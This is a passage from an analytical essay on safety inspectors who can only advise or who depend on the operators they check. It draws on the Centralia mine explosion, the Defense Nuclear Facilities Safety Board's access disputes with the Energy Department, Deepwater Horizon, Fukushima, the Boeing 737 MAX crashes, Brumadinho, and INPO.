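The 1973 reform changed whom inspectors worked for but not their powers. The Bureau of Mines had become "a production-oriented agency", according to e-WV's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation*, and separating enforcement from it removed an obvious conflict of interest. The death rate fell by more than 60% around this date. But it was already falling steeply, the 1969 law was still taking effect, and the official count of miners began to include office workers that year, which lowered the rate slightly. The fall therefore provides little evidence about the effect of making inspectors independent.

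The 1977 law is more disputed. MSHA points out that mining deaths dropped sharply under it, while a paper from the Cato Institute, which advocates limited government, argues that no reliable evidence shows that the law made mines safer. The national figures alone give the paper some support, because the death rate had been falling faster before the law than after it. The rate averaged 0.69 deaths per 1,000 miners from 1973 to 1977 and 0.52 from 1978 to 1982, a fall of 24%. The paper also claims that the law probably slowed progress, but the slower decline does not support this, because a rate that has just fallen by more than half may be harder to reduce again.

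Weeks and Fox found that death rates rose from 1979 into the first half of 1982, and they connected the increase with looser regulation and fewer inspectors. Such a link would support the view that inspectors' powers save lives, but the increase is hard to attribute to policy because the rate fluctuated so much. It was exceptionally low in 1978, at 0.41 deaths per 1,000 miners, so some increase was likely. The rate was 0.61 in 1981, fell to 0.35 in 1983 and rose again to 0.60 in 1984.

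Later researchers have far more detailed records but fewer useful comparisons. Morantz, Glickman and colleagues (2012), in *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements*, assembled data on individual mines from 1983 to 2010. MSHA inspects every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, so there are no uninspected mines for comparison. The study's tests of the effect of inspections were only exploratory.

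Their firmer result is that unionised coal mines had significantly fewer deaths and traumatic injuries, especially among large mines. Unionised mines also received longer, more frequent and more intense inspections. Inspections probably explain only part of the safety advantage, though, because the extra scrutiny was greatest at small mines while the advantage was greatest at large ones. Unions may also make mines safer by, for example, protecting miners who report a hazard before the inspector arrives.

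## Inspectors who can only advise

On 25 March 1947, coal dust exploded in the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois and killed 111 men. State and federal inspectors had been reporting the dust since 1942.

### What the inspectors at Centralia could do

Coal dust in the air can carry a flame through an entire mine, and a single badly placed blasting charge can ignite it. The precautions were cheap and well known. Crews could remove loose dust, wet the coal, and coat the tunnels with crushed limestone, called rock dust, which absorbs the flame's heat.

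Driscoll Scanlan, the state inspector for the district, repeatedly recommended these precautions. His reports went to the state's Department of Mines and Minerals, which forwarded them to the company with a letter asking it to comply. The company mostly did not comply, and the department did not prosecute. In March 1946, four officers of the miners' union, three of whom later died in the explosion, wrote to the governor, begging him to save their lives. His office passed the letter to the department.

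The 1941 law let federal inspectors enter the Centralia mine, but they could only report what they found. When the government seized the unionised mines in 1946, it became the legal operator and could presumably have closed Centralia. But the company's managers still ran the mine, and federal officials only sent them the list of violations.

Illinois law, by contrast, seems to have let Scanlan close a dangerous mine. The best-known account of the disaster, by the journalist John Bartlow Martin in *Harper's Magazine* in 1948, suggests that he was afraid to use this power because he expected the department's director, Robert Medill, to replace him with a more lenient inspector. Scanlan also said that he had warned Medill of a possible explosion and that Medill had replied that they would have to take the chance. The federal inspectors are therefore the clearer example of advice failing for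 lack of power, since Scanlan's problem was that he worked for Medill.

But both sets of reports failed for the same reasons. The managers already knew about the dust, so they learned nothing from another report, and neither they nor the state had to explain publicly why they were ignoring it.

### Advice that requires an answer

Congress tried to solve the second of these problems when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. DNFSB oversees about 100 facilities at ten US nuclear-weapons sites, where contractors handle plutonium, explosives and radioactive waste. The sites belong to the Department of Energy, which also sets their safety rules. In its annual report to Congress on its dealings with DNFSB, the Department of Energy (2026) calls itself "regulator and owner".

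DNFSB cannot make rules or impose penalties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the board's other means of influence in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Five nuclear safety experts, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, are supposed to lead about 110 staff. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites, and DNFSB publishes their weekly reports. The board can also write to the Department about a safety problem and require a report or briefing. It sent 20 letters about safety issues in fiscal year 2024, and half required a response.

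For the most serious problems, DNFSB can issue a formal recommendation, which it must publish for comment. The Secretary of Energy must accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part, normally within 45 days of publication. If the Secretary accepts any of it, the Department has another 90 days to produce an implementation plan, or 135 if it notifies Congress that it needs longer. It must then carry out the plan within a year or explain the delay to Congress. DNFSB also reports to Congress every year. However, the Department does not have to make any repairs it has not agreed to.

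Advice alone has often been enough. In 2019 DNFSB recommended better protection against accidents at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The Department reported in January 2024 that it had finished the work, and DNFSB closed the recommendation a year later. Less formal advice has also worked. In 2021 DNFSB wrote to the Department about uranium left in disused equipment at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, where it could cause an accidental nuclear chain reaction. The site has been sealing off this equipment, including five more systems in the 2025 fiscal year.

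In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the advice made a difference. DNFSB warned that ageing hoists at an underground waste repository in New Mexico endangered workers who might need them to escape. According to the Department of Energy, officials agreed that the hoists were unreliable but denied that they were unsafe. Contractors repaired one of the shafts anyway, and more repairs are planned. DNFSB may have sped up this work, but the Department needed reliable hoists to keep the repository open, so it might have done the repairs without the advice.

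The Department can also reject recommendations, as it did with one from 2019 on the tritium facilities at Savannah River in South Carolina, where an earthquake followed by a fire could expose nearby workers to radioactive gas. DNFSB responded in 2023 by requiring a yearly report on safety improvements there. The Department delivered one in May 2025 but missed the next, due in April 2026.

### One recommendation after six years

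The DNFSB issued Recommendation 2020-1, on the Department's nuclear safety requirements, on 21 February 2020. By the end of September 2024, the Department had completed 11 of the 17 milestones in its implementation plan, including all the promised work on managing ageing buildings and equipment.

Progress then stopped. In December 2024 and May 2025, the Department notified DNFSB that three of the remaining items would be late, saying it had paused work on new and revised safety standards to comply with executive orders. In the first half of 2026, the Department met none of its outstanding commitments on open recommendations.

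The Department completed 11 of 17 milestones, which is a respectable result for an adviser and far better than anything the inspectors at Centralia achieved. But under the law, the Department was supposed to finish within a year of issuing the plan. That deadline works only if Congress objects to delays, because the only penalty for missing it is having to write to Congress.

The delay also matters more than the number of milestones suggests, because the Department was planning widespread changes to the same safety rules while its work on the recommendation was stalled. DNFSB (2026) complained to the Energy Secretary in April that the Department had stopped using the system through which its own experts and DNFSB had commented on drafts. DNFSB loses its best opportunity to influence a new rule if it first sees the rule after it takes effect.

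### The dispute over access

An adviser depends on operators to share information even more than a regulator does, because only the regulator can penalise those who withhold it. For two decades, the US Department of Energy dealt with its adviser, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), under a manual that the two first developed in 1996. In May 2018 the Department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it wrote largely on its own. It argued that the manual had blurred the distinction between its own role as owner of the sites and DNFSB's role as an outside adviser.

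At a hearing that August, DNFSB staff testified that they had struggled to get information since the change. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that some of this information concerned a worker's complaint and safety problems with plutonium at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Department officials denied that their approach to safety was changing.

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) largely supported DNFSB's position. It found that the order restricted access in ways the law did not allow and conflicted with long-standing practice on DNFSB's attendance at meetings at Pantex. Congress had already amended the law in December 2019 to confirm DNFSB's authority, and the Department issued a new order in June 2020. GAO still worried that the Department might read its limited right to deny access too broadly, and recommended a written agreement. The two agencies signed one in 2022.

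GAO's worry proved justified. In a memorandum dated 10 March 2026, two senior Department officials called DNFSB "an advisory agency" and told site managers not to share draft standards or internal deliberations with it. Managers were to refer any request they thought might exceed DNFSB's authority to headquarters before providing anything.

The Department's reading is hard to reconcile with the text of the law, which entitles DNFSB to whatever access it "considers necessary" and lets the Secretary refuse only people who lack a security clearance or do not need the information for their work. There is a reasonable argument for keeping drafts private, since officials may speak less freely if outsiders are reading. But Congress had considered that problem, and the law forbids DNFSB to publish deliberative information. That ban would make little sense if the Department could refuse to hand the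 information over. The memorandum is right that DNFSB cannot direct operations and does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves.

The refusals began before the memorandum. In January 2026, the part of the Department that runs the weapons programme confirmed that DNFSB staff could no longer listen to a regular call in which its sites discuss safety problems. It also stopped sending them reports from the Nevada test site, and later resumed sending them with passages blacked out. The day after the memorandum, it stopped helping with a review of electrical testers at Pantex while it considered whether DNFSB had jurisdiction. Workers use these testers on nuclear explosives, and a stray current could be extremely dangerous. DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that it had been unable to carry out the review.

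### A board with one member

DNFSB needs three members for a quorum, and in January 2025 it fell to two when its chair's term ended. It last had all five members in 2017. A member's five-year term starts when the previous term expires, even if the seat is empty. The two remaining members had each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation, so the newest had only about three years left when they joined. Thomas Summers left in October 2025, and Patricia Lee has been the only member since.

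Without a quorum, DNFSB cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. It issued its latest recommendation in January 2024. Its staff still inspect the sites and write reports, according to a press release quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with DNFSB.

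Events since then suggest otherwise. DNFSB (2025) reported no denials of access in the first half of 2025, and the Department supplied more than 3,000 documents during that fiscal year. The backlog of unmet requests began to grow in October, the month Summers left. DNFSB (2026) reported delays but still no formal denials for the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, the Department issued eight explicit denials and left many other requests unanswered. Lee called the problems the most significant in DNFSB's history.

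The timing does not prove that the vacancies caused the refusals, because the Department was also speeding up weapons production and rewriting its rules. But some of its officials had cited the missing quorum as a reason for not replying. Lee answered that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members DNFSB has.

The situation had not improved by late 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), which introduced a briefing on 12 November, the Department was still denying requests and the White House had not nominated enough members. Neugeboren (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, that DNFSB still lacked full access to the Nevada site. Money is not the main obstacle. The defence bill the House passed in July would authorise up to $45 million for DNFSB, according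 to the Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*.

Even if Congress can still protect members of advisory bodies from dismissal, that protection would do little for DNFSB, because a president who dislikes its advice can leave its seats empty.

DNFSB also caused some of its own problems. Assessments in 2018 found that its members were so divided that staff had lost confidence in them and outsiders doubted that it could do its job. Morale has since recovered, and the staff satisfaction score rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. But an adviser can rely only on its expertise and reputation, so a public quarrel among its experts does more damage than it would at an agency that can issue orders.

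### Counting closed recommendations

The US Chemical Safety Board cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, and it has no continuing role at the plants where it investigates accidents. It tracks its recommendations until it decides to close them, and in recent years it has counted more than four-fifths as closed, which looks impressive for an advisory body.

However, the board closes a recommendation not only when the recipient does what it asked or finds an acceptable alternative, but also when events make the recommendation irrelevant or the board gives up on a recipient who refuses. Suppose the board has closed 85 of 100 recommendations, ten of them because they became irrelevant or the recipient refused. Recipients then acted on 75. If they would have made 20 of those changes anyway after a fatal accident, the board's advice produced 55 improvements. Neither the ten nor the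 20 can be calculated from the closure rate alone.

The closure rate also doesn't reflect how important each recommendation is. In 2006 the board recommended that OSHA write a national standard on combustible dust in factories, after finding that dust fires and explosions had killed 119 people in 25 years. OSHA has never issued one. This recommendation counts the same as a request that one company revise its training manual. The board can also raise its rate by asking for less, so a high rate may partly reflect modest requests.

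The advisers at the Spanish olive mills achieved only 25%, but they checked within six months. The Chemical Safety Board may wait years to check, and the recipients of its recommendations have usually just seen the harm the hazard can cause.

The board's future is uncertain. On 26 May 2026 an implosion at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people, and the board opened an investigation within a day. Soon afterwards, Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reported that a House committee was about to debate cutting the board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million. Catherine Sandoval, a former member, said the board could not keep its present staff after a cut of that size. The White House wants to abolish the board, arguing that it duplicates the work of regulators, but Congress has rejected such requests before.

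### The case for advisory inspectors

The best reason for having advisers is that they can criticise regulators, and the argument about duplication does not account for this. An agency that wrote a weak rule, or failed to enforce a good one, has a reason to blame an accident on something else. The Chemical Safety Board had no such reason when it faulted OSHA over dust. DNFSB also spends much of its time reviewing the Department's own rules. If either body could issue binding orders, it would soon have its own decisions to defend, and the same reason to blame accidents on something else.

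Defenders also argue that people speak more freely to an inspector who cannot punish them. US law encourages this by barring the use of the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The argument is plausible, especially after an accident, when witnesses fear blame. But operators may still withhold information from an inspector who can only advise. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot fine the Department of Energy or halt its work, yet the Department has withheld information from it twice in eight years, apparently because it feared embarrassment and delay.

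The operator's own calculation helps to explain when advice works. Let *c* be the cost of a repair, *h* the operator's estimate of the chance of an accident, *A* the part of the accident's cost that the operator would bear, and *R* the cost of refusing the advice publicly. The operator makes the repair if

*c* < *h* × *A* + *R*

Suppose a repair costs $1 million and an accident would cost the operator $100 million. A manager who puts the chance of an accident at 0.5% expects to lose $500,000 and does not make the repair. An inspector with enough expertise and information could convince the manager, without any enforcement power, that the chance is really 2%. The expected loss would then be $2 million, and the repair would be worthwhile.

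Suppose that workers and neighbours would bear most of the cost, leaving the operator with $30 million. Even at 2%, the operator's expected loss is only $600,000, and better advice will not change its decision. Refusing must cost it more than $400,000 on top of this expected loss. At Centralia, refusing cost almost nothing because the reports were filed away. British railway inspectors had a similar problem before 1889. They could publish their findings, but companies could put off installing the brakes and signals they recommended.

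A duty to reply publicly can raise *R*. Several American advisory bodies are supported by such a duty, though it usually applies to government agencies and not private companies.

| Advisory body | Who must reply | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Secretary of Energy | 45 days from publication |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days |
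| Chemical Safety Board | Heads of OSHA's parent department and the Environmental Protection Agency | 180 days |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | NRC, when the committee proposes a new rule | 90 days, until February 2027 |

Having to reply puts little pressure on an operator unless someone with power reads the reply. DNFSB's greatest success against the Department came in 2019, when Congress sided with the board and changed the law. The board's advice has also worked when the Department shared its aim, as at Y-12. It has worked worst since 2025, while the board has lacked a quorum to issue recommendations and has had less information to base them on, and the Department has been in a hurry to produce more weapons.

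The duty to reply is easy to remove. The NRC's reactor committee, a group of outside experts, can currently propose a new safety rule without being asked and expect an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC published a change on 17 November that will end this right on 1 February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, says the change will focus the committee on new and important safety questions, and the committee's own chair has endorsed it. The NRC could still ask the committee for advice on other matters.

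## Inspectors who depend on operators or on agencies that promote the industry

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, could halt work on an offshore oil rig, a power the advisory bodies lack. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected royalties from them. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. MMS inspectors had visited on 1 April and reported no violations.

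### An inspector that collected revenue

Four days before the explosion, MMS approved BP's plan for temporarily sealing the well. The crew misread the pressure test that was supposed to show whether the seal was holding. MMS had no rule that required such a test or explained how to do it. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) adds that the agency issued deepwater permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules to suit themselves.

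In January 2011, a national commission appointed by President Obama concluded that BP and its contractors could have prevented the blowout, and traced the immediate causes to their mistakes, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. The commission also blamed the inspectors' position within MMS, which had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*).

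MMS had problems besides the conflict of interest. KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission* (2011) quotes co-chair Bob Graham as saying that the regulators were "consistently outmatched" and lacked the expertise to enforce the rules. ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium, notes in its summary of the findings that MMS funding stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling. An inspector with no interest in royalties but the same rules and training would probably have approved the same plan. The two faults may be connected, since a department that valued MMS for its revenue had little reason to hire engineers who would slow drilling down.

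The Interior Department soon separated revenue collection from safety. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that the panel's co-chairs thought this did not go far enough, because every division of the new bureau still answered to the same senior official. In October 2011 the department gave safety inspection its own bureau, but kept it within the department that leases the seabed. Britain had gone further after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988 by moving offshore safety out of its energy department.

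### A regulator inside a promoting ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) and knocked out its electricity supply, and three reactors melted down.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the Japanese parliament set up a ten-member commission that held 900 hours of hearings. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. NISA did not order TEPCO to protect the plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, more than five metres above the ground around the reactors. The company gave NISA that figure only on 7 March 2011, four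 days before the tsunami.

Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reports that the commission called the relationship regulatory capture and the accident "clearly 'man-made'". NISA also regulated the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake. Its operator, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. Regulatory capture therefore did not make a meltdown inevitable, but it left each company to decide how high its defences should be, and TEPCO chose badly.

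In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission outside the trade ministry. In November 2024 the new regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But even an independent regulator can miss a hazard if it only checks that operators have completed a list of tasks. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) describes this "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets the tasks and treats any operator that completes them as safe. The alternative is to set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the operator decide how to meet it.

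### Official checks by the manufacturer's employees

American aircraft certification relies partly on delegated inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises a group of Boeing employees to act on its behalf, while Boeing pays them and controls their careers. Good Morning America notes that Congress mandated this arrangement. It gives the FAA access to specialists it could not easily hire, who know the aircraft better than any outsider.

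Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test and, according to Business Jet Traveler, was not required to. In 2016, an employee authorised to act for the FAA raised safety concerns inside Boeing but did not report them to the FAA either.

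The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's engineers and managers and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). In one case, the experts wanted better protection for the rudder cables against debris from a failed engine. Boeing objected, and the managers sided with the company. These managers were public officials whom Boeing neither hired nor paid, so ending delegation would not by itself have removed Boeing's influence.

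Experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary had reached a milder conclusion in January 2020, that the delegation system was sound but should be improved. Neither inquiry was disinterested, because Democratic staff wrote the House report and the FAA's parent department commissioned the other. The FAA said its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, though it welcomed the scrutiny.

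Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law forbids Boeing to interfere with their work. But in September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed one of these delegates to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

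The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation in 2025 for three years. The agency had taken back the final safety check on each new 737 MAX in 2019, but in late September 2025 it began sharing the check with Boeing, with each issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. If the FAA published the defects found in its own weeks and in Boeing's, researchers could roughly compare official and delegated inspection, which neither inquiry could do.

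### A certifier hired by the operator

The Brazilian mining company Vale chose and paid the auditors who certified its dams, yet those auditors had a power close to a stop order. Brazilian rules require a declaration of stability twice a year, and a dam without one must stop operating (iG, *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho*, 2026). The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, signed declarations for Vale's dam at Brumadinho in June and September 2018. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 272 people, counting two unborn children.

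The auditors' own calculations gave them reason to hesitate. Engineers calculate a dam's safety factor by dividing the forces that hold it in place by the forces that push it towards failure. A dam should stand if the factor is above 1, but regulations and good practice call for minimums between 1.1 and 1.6, depending on conditions. TÜV SÜD obtained 1.09 for conditions in which water cannot drain fast enough and the waste may suddenly turn to liquid, according to the *Relatório Final* of an investigation by Brazil's federal comptroller (CGU). At 1.09, a dam that lost about 8% of its strength would reach the point of failure.

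Vale had replaced its auditor, Tractebel, before the June declaration, and had passed over another firm, Potamos, for related work. The investigators treated both decisions as evidence of fraud. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that internal documents from May 2018 suggest TÜV SÜD employees warned of losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify the dam. Random assignment of auditors removed this kind of pressure in the Gujarat experiment.

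TÜV SÜD denies fraud and says that Vale changed firms for ordinary commercial reasons. It also argues that Brazil's standard set no minimum factor for liquefaction, which the investigators accepted, and that the previous auditors' assumptions would have given a figure above 1.3. This is a good reply to any suggestion that the engineers invented their numbers, as many auditors in Gujarat did. But it makes the certificate harder to defend, because the engineers signed it after their own, more cautious calculation had given a worrying result.

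The auditors also gave Vale 17 safety recommendations, which TÜV SÜD says Vale did not follow. TÜV SÜD argues that enforcing them was the authorities' job. The investigators, quoted in CGU's *Nota Técnica nº 2449/2024* (2024), respond that auditors who could not compel the repairs should have withheld the declaration until Vale made them. Withholding it was a binding power, but the auditors issued the declaration and only recommended the repairs, which left Vale with much less reason to make them.

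It is less clear how many lives a refusal would have saved. TÜV SÜD argues that a refusal would have halted the dam's operation and triggered extra safety measures, but not an evacuation of the area below. Vale had already stopped adding waste to the dam, so halting its operation might have changed little. The victims' lawyers reply that a refusal would have led to evacuations and public warnings. The comptroller's investigators left the question open because a false declaration would have been an offence even if the dam had stood.

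Courts are still deciding who was responsible:

- In Brazil, criminal hearings began on 23 February 2026, with 76 sessions planned up to May 2027, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). The defendants are Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 individuals. In June a higher court refused to stop the cases against four engineers, who argued that a police finding had undermined the charges. The police had concluded that drilling with injected water triggered the collapse, as Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reports.
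- In Munich, a civil court began hearing TÜV SÜD engineers on 2 December 2026. The 1,456 relatives and survivors, together with two municipalities, are seeking more than €600 million, and iG expects a decision in 2027. German prosecutors expect to finish a separate criminal investigation by early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

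Penalties so far have fallen mainly on Vale, which paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle US charges that it misled investors about its dams, according to NYU Law. The comptroller fined TÜV SÜD's subsidiary 18,210.51 reais, less than $4,000, and suspended the fine while it considered an appeal. A fine that small is unlikely to change how certifiers behave, but the Munich claim could be large enough to do so.

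Brazil banned dams of this design in 2020, and a court barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new certificates there. Other auditors had already become stricter. By April 2019 the mining agency had halted operations at more than 50 dams that lacked a valid declaration, many of which lacked one because auditors would not vouch for their stability. Auditors could have refused before the disaster too, but afterward the risk of prosecution made signing more dangerous for them than losing a client.

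### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The evidence so far suggests that an inspectorate tends to be lenient when operators fund and control it. The best counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO has no legal power over the companies. In his study of it, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees nevertheless credited it with a large part in making American reactors safer.

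About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch their counterparts at work and can recognise bad habits that an official checking compliance with rules might miss. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a poor rating personally embarrasses the executive whose company received it. Ratings also affect what a plant pays to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the companies jointly own and that requires INPO membership.

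The companies accept this because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Under federal law, each would have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor if the damage exceeded the responsible plant's own insurance, and all would face new rules and public hostility. Suppose a $10 million repair would reduce the chance of a major accident by 0.1 percentage points. If an accident would cost the plant's owner $5 billion, the repair saves the owner only $5 million on average, so the owner will not pay for it. If the same accident would cost the other companies $10 billion, the repair saves them another $10 million. The combined saving of $15 million exceeds the cost of the repair, so together the companies want it made.

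But they would not want every worthwhile repair. If the accident would also do $50 billion of damage that no nuclear company has to pay for, preventing it is worth $65 million to society but only $15 million to the industry. INPO would then have no financial reason to demand a repair costing $30 million, though an outside regulator would have reason to demand it.

INPO also had trouble with owners who did not care what their peers thought. It repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used its legal power to shut the plant after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about the company's management, and its leaders soon left, possibly because of this peer pressure.

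Japan offers a rough test of what such a body could do without a strong regulator. In 2005 its nuclear industry created an institute partly modelled on INPO, and TEPCO also belonged to an international association that conducts peer reviews. Neither got TEPCO to protect Fukushima against a large tsunami. The test is rough because these reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant, not on whether its design could survive a rare natural disaster. But the outcome is consistent with the Peach Bottom case, and INPO would probably achieve much less if operators did not fear the NRC.

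American reactors became more reliable under the combined oversight of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its own requirements over the same period, so INPO's contribution is unclear. Neither the NRC nor INPO noticed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio until 2002.

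The national commission on Deepwater Horizon wanted the oil industry to create an institute like INPO, but doubted that the industry's main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, could run one. The association both lobbied for drilling and wrote safety standards, and the commission thought this had compromised it, according to ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission*. INPO, by contrast, leaves lobbying to another organisation. The oil industry still set up its safety centre within the American Petroleum Institute.

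### The dispute over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

If INPO depends on a regulator that operators fear, doubts about the NRC's independence matter for INPO too. The present dispute began when President Trump dismissed a commissioner in 2025, but critics also point to changes in the NRC's staff and duties. Executive orders required the NRC to reduce its workforce, license reactors faster and rewrite many of its safety rules. The NRC has replaced few of the staff who left. Nearly 60 people joined in the administration's first year, compared with nearly 350 the year before, according to a ProPublica investigation that Grist republished. An oil and gas lawyer who had worked on cuts at the Energy Department became the NRC's top attorney. ProPublica also reported that a visiting official had handed out a reactor company's hats at the NRC's offices, which dismayed staff who were supposed to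 monitor such firms.

Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane says that "we do not know whose interests it is serving". Kathryn Huff, whose job was to promote nuclear power when she ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, warns that regulatory capture led directly to Fukushima and Chernobyl.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's current chair, says the agency is still independent, and the White House says the president can fire commissioners like any other presidential appointees. Some supporters of nuclear power outside government think the agency had become too slow. Brett Rampal, of the consultancy Veriten, describes it as "frozen in time". These critics have a point, because a regulator can be slow without being careful.

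The executive orders told the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, to create a way for companies to test new reactor designs. This is the formal change that most resembles the old Japanese arrangement, because a promoter of the industry will again judge the safety of some commercial designs, as the Atomic Energy Commission did before 1974. The NRC remains a separate agency, and its conduct will be better evidence of its independence than its staffing. If it refused a licence that the White House wanted, or closed a plant during a power shortage, that would count strongly in Nieh's favour.

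### What accident inquiries cannot show

Inquiries have an advantage over statistics because investigators can demand internal emails and question witnesses about what inspectors knew. But governments hold inquiries only after something has gone wrong. If 80% of all inspectors in dangerous industries had a conflict of interest, and conflicts had no effect on safety, there would still be about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four of these accidents involved one. The accidents were also chosen here because they illustrate dependence, which further weakens the pattern as evidence. To know whether dependence raises the risk, researchers would need to know how often dependent inspectors oversee plants that never have an accident.

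Independent inspectors can also fail to prevent disasters. The Upper Big Branch mine exploded fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon did. The mine's federal inspectors did not collect royalties or work for a ministry that promoted the industry, and they had the power to order miners out of the mine.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. If two of 100 dams with a safety factor of 1.09 collapse, an inquiry into either will find that the auditors signed despite a worrying figure, but nobody will investigate the other 98. Signing may still have been wrong, since a 2% chance of killing hundreds of people is far too high, but investigators who see only the collapse may think the auditors should have expected it.

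*Lessons From Fukushima* reports that the people behind each of the four major Fukushima inquiries expected the others to be biased, and that this mistrust influenced whom they appointed and how they worked. Agreement among such inquiries is more persuasive than a single report, but all four studied the same accident. They could establish that NISA knew about the tsunami risk and did not act, but they could not show how often an independent regulator would have done the same.

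## Private and worker inspectors with binding powers

The auditors at Brumadinho could have halted the dam's operation only by refusing to sign a certificate. A few other inspectors outside government have stronger powers. In Bangladesh, a contract let engineers cut dangerous factories off from many of their customers. In New South Wales, a statute lets inspectors employed by a miners' union suspend work at a coal mine. Merchant ships need a certificate from a private society, which can withdraw it if the owner neglects repairs.

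### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, cracks opened in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories. An engineer called the building unsafe but had no power to keep workers out. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. The factories ordered their workers back the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had checked working conditions at two of the factories for Western buyers, but such audits did not examine structural safety.

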